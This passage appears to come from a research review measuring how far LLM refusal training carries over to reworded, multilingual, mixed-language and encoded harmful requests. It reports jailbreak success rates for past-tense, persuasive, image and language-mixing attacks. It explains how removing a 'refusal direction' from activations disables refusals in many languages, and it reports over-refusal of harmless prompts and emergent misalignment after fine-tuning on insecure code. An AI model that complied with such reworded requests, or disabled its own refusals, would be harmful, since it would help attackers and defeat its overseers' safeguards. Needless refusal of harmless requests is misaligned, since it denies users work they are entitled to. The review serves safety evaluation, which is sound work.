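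The averages for one turn and several turns are similar, but results for individual requests often differed greatly between the two. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn. The format that caused more failures also varied by model. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed on 3% of requests in plain text but 72% when the text was in one plain image, whereas GPT-4o mini failed on 9% in plain text and 3% in the image. A developer couldn't have used one model's results to predict which format would cause more failures in the other model.

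Broomfield and colleagues propose a guardrail that doesn't require new training. A model first rewrites the whole input as a plain English instruction. If the main model refuses that instruction, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the main model answers the original input. A harmful answer can get through only if the main model fails to refuse the plain version or the system fails to detect the refusal. In effect, the guardrail turns an unfamiliar prompt into one that resembles the refusal training data.

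The guardrail cut the failure rate from 44% to 6% on the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used system from Nvidia, had a similar failure rate of 7% but refused 42% of harmless prompts.

These results are good, but the guardrail works only if the rewriting preserves the harmful intent and the model refuses once that intent is plain, and either step can fail. In the same study, GPT-4o failed to refuse 10% of the plain-text requests. The test covered only two layouts, so it doesn't show how well the guardrail would handle changes of tense or persuasive stories.

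### Refusals that the model can produce but usually doesn't

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models fail to refuse reworded harmful requests because they can't recognise the harm or because refusal training doesn't get them to use what they know. They trained Llama 3.1 models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests. They sampled up to 128 answers to each test prompt and counted an attack as successful only if the best answer was still unsafe.

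This is the reverse of the any-of-20 test, because the model passes if even one of its answers is safe. With 64 answers, the 8-billion-parameter model's failure rate fell from 50% to 20% on past-tense requests. It fell from 92% to 32% on persuasive rewordings, which often place the request in a fictional scenario.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge about safety but doesn't use it consistently. The sampling results are weaker evidence for this than they look. If attacks count as successful only when all 64 tries at a prompt fail, a model that failed 90% of the time on every prompt would have an attack success rate of only about 0.1%, assuming the tries are independent. Even a model that refused at random 5% of the time, whether or not the prompt was harmful, would refuse at least once in 64 tries on about 96% of prompts. To show that the refusals reflect knowledge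 of harm, we would need evidence that they are rarer on harmless prompts.

They also argue that short stock refusals teach a superficial shortcut. They start from the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, in which the error on a new source depends on how differently the model represents the two sources. In plots of the model's internal activity, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful ones, but the reworded attacks were mixed in with the helpful ones. Two-dimensional plots can mislead, as noted earlier, but the effect of adding data also supports the argument. When the training set grew from 800 harmful requests to 5,000, the 8-billion-parameter model's failures on plain requests fell from 7.5% to 3.5%, but its failures rose from 84% to 92% on persuasive rewordings and from 31.5% to 45.5% on popular jailbreak templates. The larger set also had a smaller share of harmful requests,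 so the amount of data may not be the only cause.

Their remedy is to train the model to reason before it answers. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step reasoning following guidelines such as considering several approaches and rating the safety of each step. The researchers kept only the examples that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then trained the model on them without showing it the guidelines. The table compares the two methods for the 8-billion-parameter model, with one answer per prompt.

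| Test prompts | Refusal training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% |
| Popular jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% |
| Persuasive rewordings | 92% | 44% |

None of these rewordings was in the training data, so the improvement did transfer to prompts the models hadn't been trained on. But it was uneven, and a 44% failure rate is too high for any useful guarantee. The models kept their average scores on coding, mathematics and tool use, but those tests don't measure whether models wrongly refuse harmless prompts that look harmful.

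Another test used PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps revising a prompt until it works. Reasoning training reduced PAIR's success rate from 96% to 68% on the smaller model and from 94% to 58% on the 70-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful prompts relied on invented roles or scenarios. They added an instruction to watch for harm even in virtual situations, and the rates fell to 14% and 4%. The same instruction did little or nothing for the models with ordinary refusal training. So reasoning training made the models much easier to correct, but someone first had to see how the attack worked. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) later tested guidelines that a model writes for itself. These improved the balance between safety and over-refusal, but adaptive attacks still succeeded.

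### Measurements from 2026

Recent results suggest that ordinary paraphrases barely change the average failure rate, although whether a model refuses a particular request can still depend on the wording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 370 harmful requests. They presented each request in its original wording and as an English paraphrase, an indirect question and two versions involving Chinese.

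Paraphrasing in English moved GPT-4o's failure rate from 5.4% to 7.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 14.3%. No alternative form raised the failure rate for all five models, and most of the statistically significant changes were improvements. But the requests that failed differed between wordings, and between 5% and 13% of all requests got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.8% of requests failed in at least one of the five forms, nearly twice the share that failed in the original wording.

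Testing five forms of a request also gives a model five chances to fail, so Zhou and colleagues checked how many failures repetition alone would add. They sent the original wording five times to two of the models, with sampling randomness set to a minimum, and found no new failures among 370 requests. They also checked whether the reworded versions kept the harmful intent. When they excluded those that had lost it, the totals changed little for the three models they report.

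A guarantee about average behavior might therefore hold fairly well for ordinary paraphrases, even though a guarantee about an individual request would not. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the leading chat models of late 2026 may behave differently.

Rewording affects harmless prompts too. In the same study, 6% to 18% of harmless prompts got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in another. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), a model never refused to list local doctors or nursing homes, but it refused 64% to 84% of the time when asked about advice or trust. These wordings differ somewhat in meaning, but hardly in harmfulness.

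Newer systems still have gaps of this kind. In November 2026, *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested image generators with requests for signs bearing harmful messages, written either as direct statements or in another form that expressed the same view. On 300 requests that OpenAI's gpt-image-2 had blocked in a first screening, it returned an image for 16.3% of the direct statements and 43.3% of the alternatives. Nearly all the returned images still endorsed the harmful claim. The difference was smaller on 100 randomly chosen requests from the same collection, with images returned for 78% of the direct statements and 91% of the alternatives. The text model Qwen3.5-VL-27B also refused direct statements more often (29.6%) than the alternatives (19.4%).

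Whether a model refuses can depend on the setting of a request as well as its grammar. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals change when a model has access to a tool, even before anyone tells it to use the tool.

Guard models, which classify requests or actions instead of answering, may be less sensitive to rewording. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that rewording in English changed their verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than their own random variation did. This is encouraging for systems that put a separate guard in front of the main model, but the figure is an average over paraphrases that were not chosen to fool the guard.

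### The next kind of rewording

A fix for one kind of attack can fail to stop another. R2D2's developers trained it specifically against prompts that end in optimized strings of characters, yet past-tense questions succeeded on 98% of requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried such strings, optimized on a different model, on two OpenAI models. The strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. With the same judge, the success rate of past-tense questions rose from 47% to 65% between the two models, so testing only with the strings would have made the problem look nearly solved.

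The fine-tuned model that refused 61% of harmless prompts may well refuse harmful requests in wordings nobody has tried, but that wouldn't show that it recognises harmful intent. A claim that refusals transfer therefore needs both the failure rate and the over-refusal rate.

A better experiment would leave whole kinds of rewording out of training. Developers could train on seven of the eight grammatical forms, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each form. Success would be some evidence that refusals carry over to a ninth grammatical form, but weaker evidence that they carry over to fictional scenarios or split images.

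Testing a handful of kinds of rewording can't support a strong guarantee. Suppose developers tested a finished model on eight new kinds, drawn at random from a large population, and it passed on all of them. They could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on at most 31% of the kinds in that population. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 kinds without a failure. Nobody has defined such a population, and an attacker wouldn't choose from it at random.

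## Do refusals carry over to other languages and to encoded text?

Most safety training is in English, so a request in Zulu or in a simple code may look nothing like the training prompts. If the safety data contained no Zulu, the density ratio is infinite and no sampling argument applies. Refusals can still carry over if the network handles a request similarly in different languages. In recent experiments, refusals usually carried over to other languages, with a few large exceptions. There is much less evidence on encoded text.

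### Mismatched generalization

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt suggested why requests in unusual forms got past the chat models of the time. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may learn to follow instructions in a language or code in which it never learned to refuse. They called this mismatched generalization.

A simple formula makes the idea more precise. For one kind of text, let $a$ be the share of harmful requests that the model could answer usefully if it tried, and $r$ the share of those that it refuses. Then

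$$\text{failure rate} = a\,(1-r).$$

Pretraining mostly raises $a$, and safety training raises $r$. If the hypothesis is right, failures should be rare in English, where $r$ is high, and in languages the model can barely write, where $a$ is low. They should be most common in languages the model writes well but had little safety training in.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had failure rates of roughly 8.5% in French, 33.0% in Polish and 38.6% in Korean, but only 6.3% in Georgian and 4.1% in Welsh. The low rates in Georgian and Welsh probably reflect the model's poor command of those languages, although failure rates alone can't confirm that.

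Other models don't fit the pattern. Neuwinger and colleagues started with 200 harmful English requests from the HarmBench benchmark. For each one, a language model marked the words that made it harmful, translated the rest and filled the gaps with harmful terms in the new language. Filling the gaps with harmless terms instead produced a matching set of harmless requests for measuring over-refusal. The table gives results for some larger open models, averaged over the translated requests in 59 languages.

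| Model | Failure rate, English originals | Failure rate, other languages | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

Olmo behaved as the 2023 hypothesis would suggest, but Llama failed more often in English than in translation. The translated requests also contain some different harmful terms, so language isn't the only difference. Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS rarely failed in any language, though GPT-OSS refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Its true over-refusal rate is probably lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked. Mismatched generalization is therefore still a plausible explanation of how a language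 gap arises, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular current model has one.

### Languages left out of the safety data

Outsiders rarely know which languages a developer's safety data included, so a high failure rate in Polish doesn't by itself show that refusals failed to carry over. A better experiment is to tune a model in some languages and test it in others.

Neuwinger and colleagues tuned three small open models, which already had some safety training, on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages. They then tested the models in 60 languages, including 16 that were not used in the tuning. The tuning and test requests came from different collections, so in those 16 languages both the request and the language were new to this stage of training.

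Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained their models in only English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested them in those four languages and in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese, using the 315 harmful requests of the MultiJail benchmark. The table compares average failure rates before and after each group's tuning. The two groups used different requests and judges, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

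| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Untrained languages, before | Untrained languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B (Neuwinger and colleagues) | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B (Neuwinger and colleagues) | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Neuwinger and colleagues) | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (Qin and colleagues) | 9.7% | 1.3% | 28.9% | 2.5% |
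| Qwen3-8B (Qin and colleagues) | 13.7% | 2.2% | 27.0% | 15.2% |

In the first four rows, refusals transferred almost completely on average, but some languages did much worse than the average. The failure rate of Apertus, a Swiss model, fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, while its average in the other 14 untrained languages fell to 1.4%. Someone who relied on the 2.3% average for all 16 languages would underestimate the failure rate for Zulu speakers by a factor of four.

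Transfer to a language was only loosely linked to whether the training data included a close relative, such as Croatian for Bosnian. Apertus's failure rate in Basque, which has no known relatives, fell from 13.7% to 1.7%. Zulu improved the least, though it belongs to the same family as Swahili, which was among the training languages.

Training on a language didn't guarantee success either. Olmo's failure rate in Amharic, a training language, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. One possible reason is that the tuning data, which also contained helpful answers in Amharic, increased Olmo's ability to write the language more than its tendency to refuse. In that case, $a$ would have risen faster than $r$ in the formula above.

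Most of the high average for Qwen3-8B in untrained languages comes from Swahili, where the failure rate fell from 94.9% to 67.6%. Qin and colleagues count an answer as a failure if it is harmful or unusable, and after tuning 61.0% of the Swahili answers were unusable and only 6.7% were harmful. Some of the unusable answers were garbled or irrelevant text, even when the model had correctly identified the harm while reasoning in English. Javanese is a clearer case of weak transfer, because the failure rate fell only from 19.7% to 16.8% and Qin and colleagues report that unusable answers were negligible outside Swahili.

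In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed one language at a time (Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali) from the tuning data for Gemma 2 9B, then tested the model in that language. Its average MultiJail failure rate across the five languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell sharply in Korean (10.2% to 1.9%) and Nepali (13.7% to 2.9%), and less in Bengali (13.0% to 7.3%). In Afrikaans it fell from 4.4% to 2.9%, only about five requests fewer.

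### The price in harmless requests

A model could lower all of these failure rates by refusing more often in every language. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore added many harmless requests, paired with helpful answers, to the tuning data. The models first learned to imitate good answers and then learned from preferences between their own answers. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the models refused, averaged over all the non-English test languages.

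| Model | Before tuning | After imitation | After preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

For Apertus and Llama, over-refusal ended near or below its original level, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain the improvement in safety. For Olmo, that tendency may explain part of the improvement. The averages combine trained and untrained languages, so they don't show whether over-refusal was worse in Zulu than in French.

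The result also depends on which harmless requests the testers use. On OR-Bench, a separate collection, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the main judge rated about 20% of those prompts harmful, so a perfect model would refuse some of them. Llama's score on a school mathematics test also fell, from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect this drop has more to do with the general instruction data than with the safety examples.

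Miao and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts are in English. After tuning, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3-8B, or from 4 prompts to 14. These rates are low, but they provide little evidence of how often the models refuse harmless requests in Korean or Bengali.

### Same languages, different training methods

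How far refusals carry over to other languages depends on the training method and the languages in the data. Qin and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B in the same four languages with several methods and tested each version in Swahili, where the original model failed on 69.5% of requests. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the failure rate to 50.8%, direct preference optimization to 53.3%, and their own method, self-distillation, to 4.1%. ORPO, another preference method, raised it to 77.5%.

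Self-distillation uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher reads a harmful request $x$ in Bengali, for example, together with its English version $x_{\mathrm{en}}$ and an instruction $c$ to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student is the same model, but it reads only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token of an answer $y$. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the basic loss is

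$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, x_{\mathrm{en}}, c, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and the reference model, which acts as the teacher, stays fixed. The full method puts more weight on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. Developers need translated requests but no example answers.

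Before any training, Llama 3 8B failed on 21.2% of requests across the ten languages by itself and on 3.8% in the teacher's role, where it was also given the extra text. So the model could already refuse in these languages when it had the English version. It may have misunderstood the original requests, or understood them without recognising that it should refuse. These results can't distinguish between the two, because an English translation would help with either problem.

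After training, the student failed on only 2.0% of requests, fewer than its teacher, which imitation doesn't obviously explain. The heavier weight on some tokens may have made the student more likely to refuse in general, perhaps including harmless requests. The model kept its scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but those tests don't measure how often it refuses harmless requests.

In the six untrained languages, the student's failure rate fell by 91%, but its average KL divergence from the teacher fell by only 30%. The average divergence was a poor indicator of how often the model gave harmful answers, as with the KL penalty in RLHF.

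### Training in English only

Miao and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that refusals depend on. They identified neurons that contributed strongly to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary answers, then traced connections between such neurons in neighbouring layers. Some of these connections, which they call safety pathways, were the same in English and other languages.

To test whether the shared pathways mattered, they replaced the activity of the neurons on those pathways with their average activity on harmless prompts. On a translated version of the AdvBench benchmark, Qwen3-8B's failure rate in languages other than English rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Replacing activity on an equal number of random pathways left it at 32.3%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 31.4% to 52.7%, again with almost no change for random pathways. This is fairly direct evidence that refusals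 in other languages rely on some of the same machinery as refusals in English.

If so, training that machinery in English should also help elsewhere. Miao and colleagues analyse when it does. Let $L_E$ be the training loss on English refusals and $L_S$ the loss on refusals in Swahili. Suppose that training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce $L_E + \alpha L_S$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the Swahili examples. Considering only the shared parameters, the Swahili loss changes by approximately

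$$-\eta\,\big(\nabla L_S \cdot \nabla L_E + \alpha\,\|\nabla L_S\|^2\big).$$

With English data only, $\alpha$ is zero, and the Swahili loss falls only if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. Swahili examples add a second term that is never negative, so they help even where the gradients disagree. The approximation describes one small step, and a lower loss on refusals doesn't limit the failure rate after thousands of steps.

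Their experiments fit this account. In Gemma 2 9B, refusals learned in English carried over widely to other languages. Tuning on English data alone lowered its average MultiJail failure rate from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding other languages lowered it to 2.3%. Qwen3-8B still needed examples in more languages. It failed on 23.4% of requests after English-only tuning and on 8.3% after multilingual tuning.

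### Requests in two languages

People who speak several languages often mix them, and an attacker may do so on purpose. Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested prompts that mix languages in October (*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, 2026). They also ran the earlier comparison of English paraphrases.

They divided each harmful request into an instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful action the script should perform. Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine combinations. The connecting words stayed in English. They started with 300 requests and kept the 190 for which all nine versions passed automatic checks. The table shows how often four models gave harmful answers to some of the English and Spanish versions.

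| Model | All English | Instruction in Spanish | Harmful action in Spanish | Both in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% |

For three of the models, translating the harmful action into Spanish led to more harmful answers than translating the instruction did. The harmful action is usually the longer part, so the reason could be the amount of Spanish text rather than its role in the sentence. The results for Chinese were less consistent. Mistral gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate whether the instruction (18.9%) or the action (19.5%) was in Chinese.

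GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests in every combination, so its refusals carried over well to these mixtures. But Chinese and Spanish both have plenty of training text, and only three of the selected requests were about chemical or biological harm.

Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a drop in refusals as an equal rise in harm. A model may fail to refuse because it misread the request, and write something useless or harmless. When the instruction was in Spanish and the action in Chinese, Gemini refused 84.7% of requests and gave harmful answers to 11.6%, so at least 3.7% of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful. GPT-5.4-mini failed to refuse up to 2.6% of requests, depending on the combination, but never gave harmful answers to more than 1.1%.

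The researchers compared how often four models refused when the instruction was translated and when the action was translated, in two languages. Only Mistral's difference in Spanish, 13.7 percentage points, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For harmful answers, the Spanish differences for Gemini and DeepSeek were also significant after a separate correction covering those two models.

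To test whether misunderstanding explained the differences, they separately asked Gemini to restate both parts of each prompt, which it did correctly for about 70% of them. Among requests it restated correctly in both versions, the difference in refusals was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, compared with 5.3 for each language over all requests. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause. But the requests Gemini could restate after translation may differ from the rest in other ways, so the check isn't conclusive.

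### Translations and judges

A poor translation can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that can't interpret a garbled request can't give a harmful answer, and the tester counts the response as safe. Native or fluent speakers rated the prompts of Neuwinger and colleagues 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, but the ratings covered only 11 languages, with one or two raters for each. Zhou and colleagues translated their text back into English and compared its spelling with the original. Phrases translated separately matched the original about as closely as whole sentences did, though texts with similar spelling can still differ in meaning.

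Translated tests may also miss harmful requests that depend on local knowledge. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic harmful terms with local groups, places or events. When they kept the rest of the wording the same, the models failed about equally often with local and generic terms, but fewer than half of the requests that caused a failure in at least one version did so in both. A test using only translations can therefore give about the right average failure rate and still miss many of the requests that cause failures.

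Another source of error is the language models that judge which answers are harmful. Two other models rejudged a sample of answers from the experiments of Neuwinger and colleagues, and agreed with the main judge on 71% and 74% of answers to harmful requests. Agreement was weaker in languages with less training text. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For one of the judges, Llama Guard 4, it was 0.53 in English and 0.31 in the languages with the least training text.

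The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion. Under the main judge, the original Apertus model's failure rate was 4.1 points higher on translated HarmBench requests than on English ones, but under Llama Guard 4 it was 1.6 points lower. The effect of tuning is more robust, since tuning lowered Apertus's failure rate by 6.5 to 13.1 points under all three judges. Qin and colleagues also had three judges score the same answers. Self-distillation brought large improvements under all three, though which version of it was best depended on the judge.

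Two people checked 185 answers from the component-translation experiment. The main judge's labels matched their final labels on 182 answers for refusal and 178 for harmfulness. The judge marked 20 answers as harmful, but the people labeled only 14 of those harmful. The other six are 3.5% of the 170 answers that the people considered safe. This error rate must vary between models, because the same judge marked only 5 of GPT-5.4-mini's 2,691 answers as harmful.

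False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% will appear to fail about 1.1% of the time. Some of the 1% to 3% of failures that remain in the tuned models could be false alarms, and the judges may also have missed real failures. None of these experiments could confirm a failure rate as low as 0.1% without people checking many more answers.

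### Coverage and comprehension

Researchers have tested missing safety data more directly than any other possible explanation for the gaps between languages. Adding languages to the tuning data helped, but the languages left out often improved nearly as much as those included. A language's absence from the safety data is therefore not enough to predict that refusals will fail in that language.

Testing the effect of pretraining coverage is much harder, because it would require pretraining several models with different amounts of text in each language. Miao and colleagues found that languages with more pretraining text generally had internal safety signals more like those of English, but those languages also differ in other ways, such as how well translation programs handle them. Zhou and colleagues list pretraining coverage and safety-data coverage as separate explanations for their results,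 but tested neither.

Understanding a request isn't always enough for a model to refuse it. Even when Gemini could restate both parts of a request, its refusals depended on which part was in another language. When answering in Swahili, Qwen3-8B recognised harmful intent in its reasoning but couldn't write a proper refusal.

### Encoded text

A code can hide every word that would normally trigger a refusal, but a model that knows the code can still read the request. Encoded requests were one of the original examples of mismatched generalization. Models had learned some common encodings from web text, but their safety training apparently didn't cover requests written in them.

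A model that reasons before answering has a chance to decode an encoded request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to reason explicitly about safety. A model first answered prompts with the relevant safety rules in the system prompt. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules. During reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the rules scored its answers.

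OpenAI illustrates the result with a request for advice on avoiding the police, written in a simple letter-substitution code. The user told the model to answer in plain text without showing the decoded message. In its reasoning, the o1 model decoded the request, identified the attempt to trick it and considered the rules. It then refused. OpenAI also reports that this kind of training generalizes strongly to safety scenarios outside the training distribution.

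The example shows how refusals could transfer to encoded text. Once the model has decoded the request, it has a plain-English version, which its safety training covers well. The English version in self-distillation and the plain-English rewriting in the guardrail described earlier have a similar role. We can't tell from one example how often a model both decodes a request and refuses it, or how it handles a code that is absent from the safety data.

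A good result on encoded text can also stop holding when models get better at decoding. Suppose a weak model can decode and answer 5% of encoded harmful requests and refuses none of them. Its failure rate is 5%, which looks fairly safe. If a stronger successor can handle 90% of the requests and also refuses none, its failure rate rises to 90%. To get back to 5%, it would have to refuse about 94% of the requests it can handle. The same applies to languages that a model is only beginning to learn, and this may be what happened with Olmo and Amharic.

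A useful test would therefore measure decoding and refusing separately. Testers could leave several codes out of the safety data, check with harmless text how well the model reads each one, and then try harmful requests in the codes it can read. They would also need to count refusals of harmless encoded requests. Even a good result would cover only the codes they tried, and an attacker can invent a new one and explain it in the prompt.

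## Can one predict on which new prompts tuning will fail?

Nobody can test every language, code and rewording, so developers would benefit from being able to predict which prompts a tuned model will handle badly. Researchers have tried to do this using the numbers inside the network and the model's behaviour on other prompts. Their predictions usually beat guessing, but most concern averages over groups of prompts, and they can miss a group on which the model nearly always fails.

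### The refusal direction

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that English refusals depend largely on a single direction in this space. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same direction matters in other languages.

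To find it, they run a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, record the activations $x$ at one layer and one token position near the end of the prompt, and subtract the averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x.$$

Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate. The researchers keep the one whose removal reduces refusals most on separate prompts, after discarding candidates that disturb the model's other behaviour too much. To remove the direction, they scale $r$ to length 1, call the result $\hat r$, and subtract from every activation the part that lies along it:

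$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

In two dimensions with $\hat r = (1, 0)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ would become $(0, 4)$. They do this at every layer and token. To strengthen refusals, they add a multiple of $r$ at a single layer.

Wang and colleagues translated the prompts into 13 languages and tested the models on 572 harmful requests in each. Removing the direction computed from English prompts made all the models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. In three models, removing any one of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all languages.

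Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages, because those three models answered between 57% and 83% of harmful Yoruba requests before any intervention. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

One language is too few to show what happens where refusals are weak. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) repeated the experiment with three more languages on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

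| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English direction transferred to all three languages. The increases in answered requests look small in Bashkir and Tajik because the model already answered most of them, but removing the English direction eliminated 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English requests, and removing it made the model refuse Bashkir requests more often, the opposite of the expected effect.

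The directions from the two poorly protected languages seem to have been much weaker and less consistent than the English and Belarusian ones. Ivanova concludes that they don't reliably work on any language, which seems slightly too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (95% interval 68% to 76%).

The choice of layer may partly explain this. The English and Belarusian directions came from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did at layers 20 to 25. Translation errors could also have weakened the results, since Ivanova checked the machine translations through related or neighbouring languages (Russian, Turkish and Farsi). These rates count useless answers as well as harmful ones.

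### What a shared direction implies

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever $\hat r \cdot x$ is above 2, and that harmful requests average 4 in English and 1 in Bashkir. The direction is the same in both languages, and removing it would stop refusals in both. Yet the model refuses the typical harmful request in English and answers the typical one in Bashkir. Whether it refuses a new prompt depends on how far that prompt moves the activations along the direction, which we can't work out from the direction alone.

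The experiments fit this explanation. Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model could refuse many of the requests it had been answering. Wang and colleagues also found that in languages other than English, harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart by their activations. The activations of harmful requests that the model answered tended to lie between the two groups.

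The separation between the groups does not reliably predict which languages are at risk. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. Across Ivanova's three languages plus English and Yoruba, ranking by score nearly matched ranking by compliance, with only Bashkir and Tajik swapped. But in the earlier study, Llama 3.1 8B had a score of 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, although it answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. A developer who relied on the score would have tested German instead of Yoruba.

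Because the refusal direction is shared across languages, anyone who can edit a model's activations can use English prompts alone to disable its refusals in many languages. The shared direction also gives some reason to expect that refusal training in English will help in other languages, as it did for Gemma 2 9B in the experiments with safety pathways.

### Emergent misalignment

Tuning can fail to improve answers to new prompts, and it can also make them worse, even when the prompts seem unrelated to the tuning data. Betley and colleagues discovered a case of this by accident when they fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes. The models then gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. Other researchers produced the same effect, now known as emergent misalignment, by tuning models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. A developer who checked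 only the prompts in the tuning set, or others from the same source, would miss it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread of misalignment is predictable. Their August 2026 study also shows how much it depends on details of the data. When they rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

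Tuned models don't always share the internal direction behind the bad behaviour either. When Li and colleagues trained an Olmo model on bad medical advice, 4.5% of its answers to a standard set of questions were coherent and misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. So an intervention that worked on one tuned model made another worse, even though both started from the same parameters.

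### Distance from the training prompts

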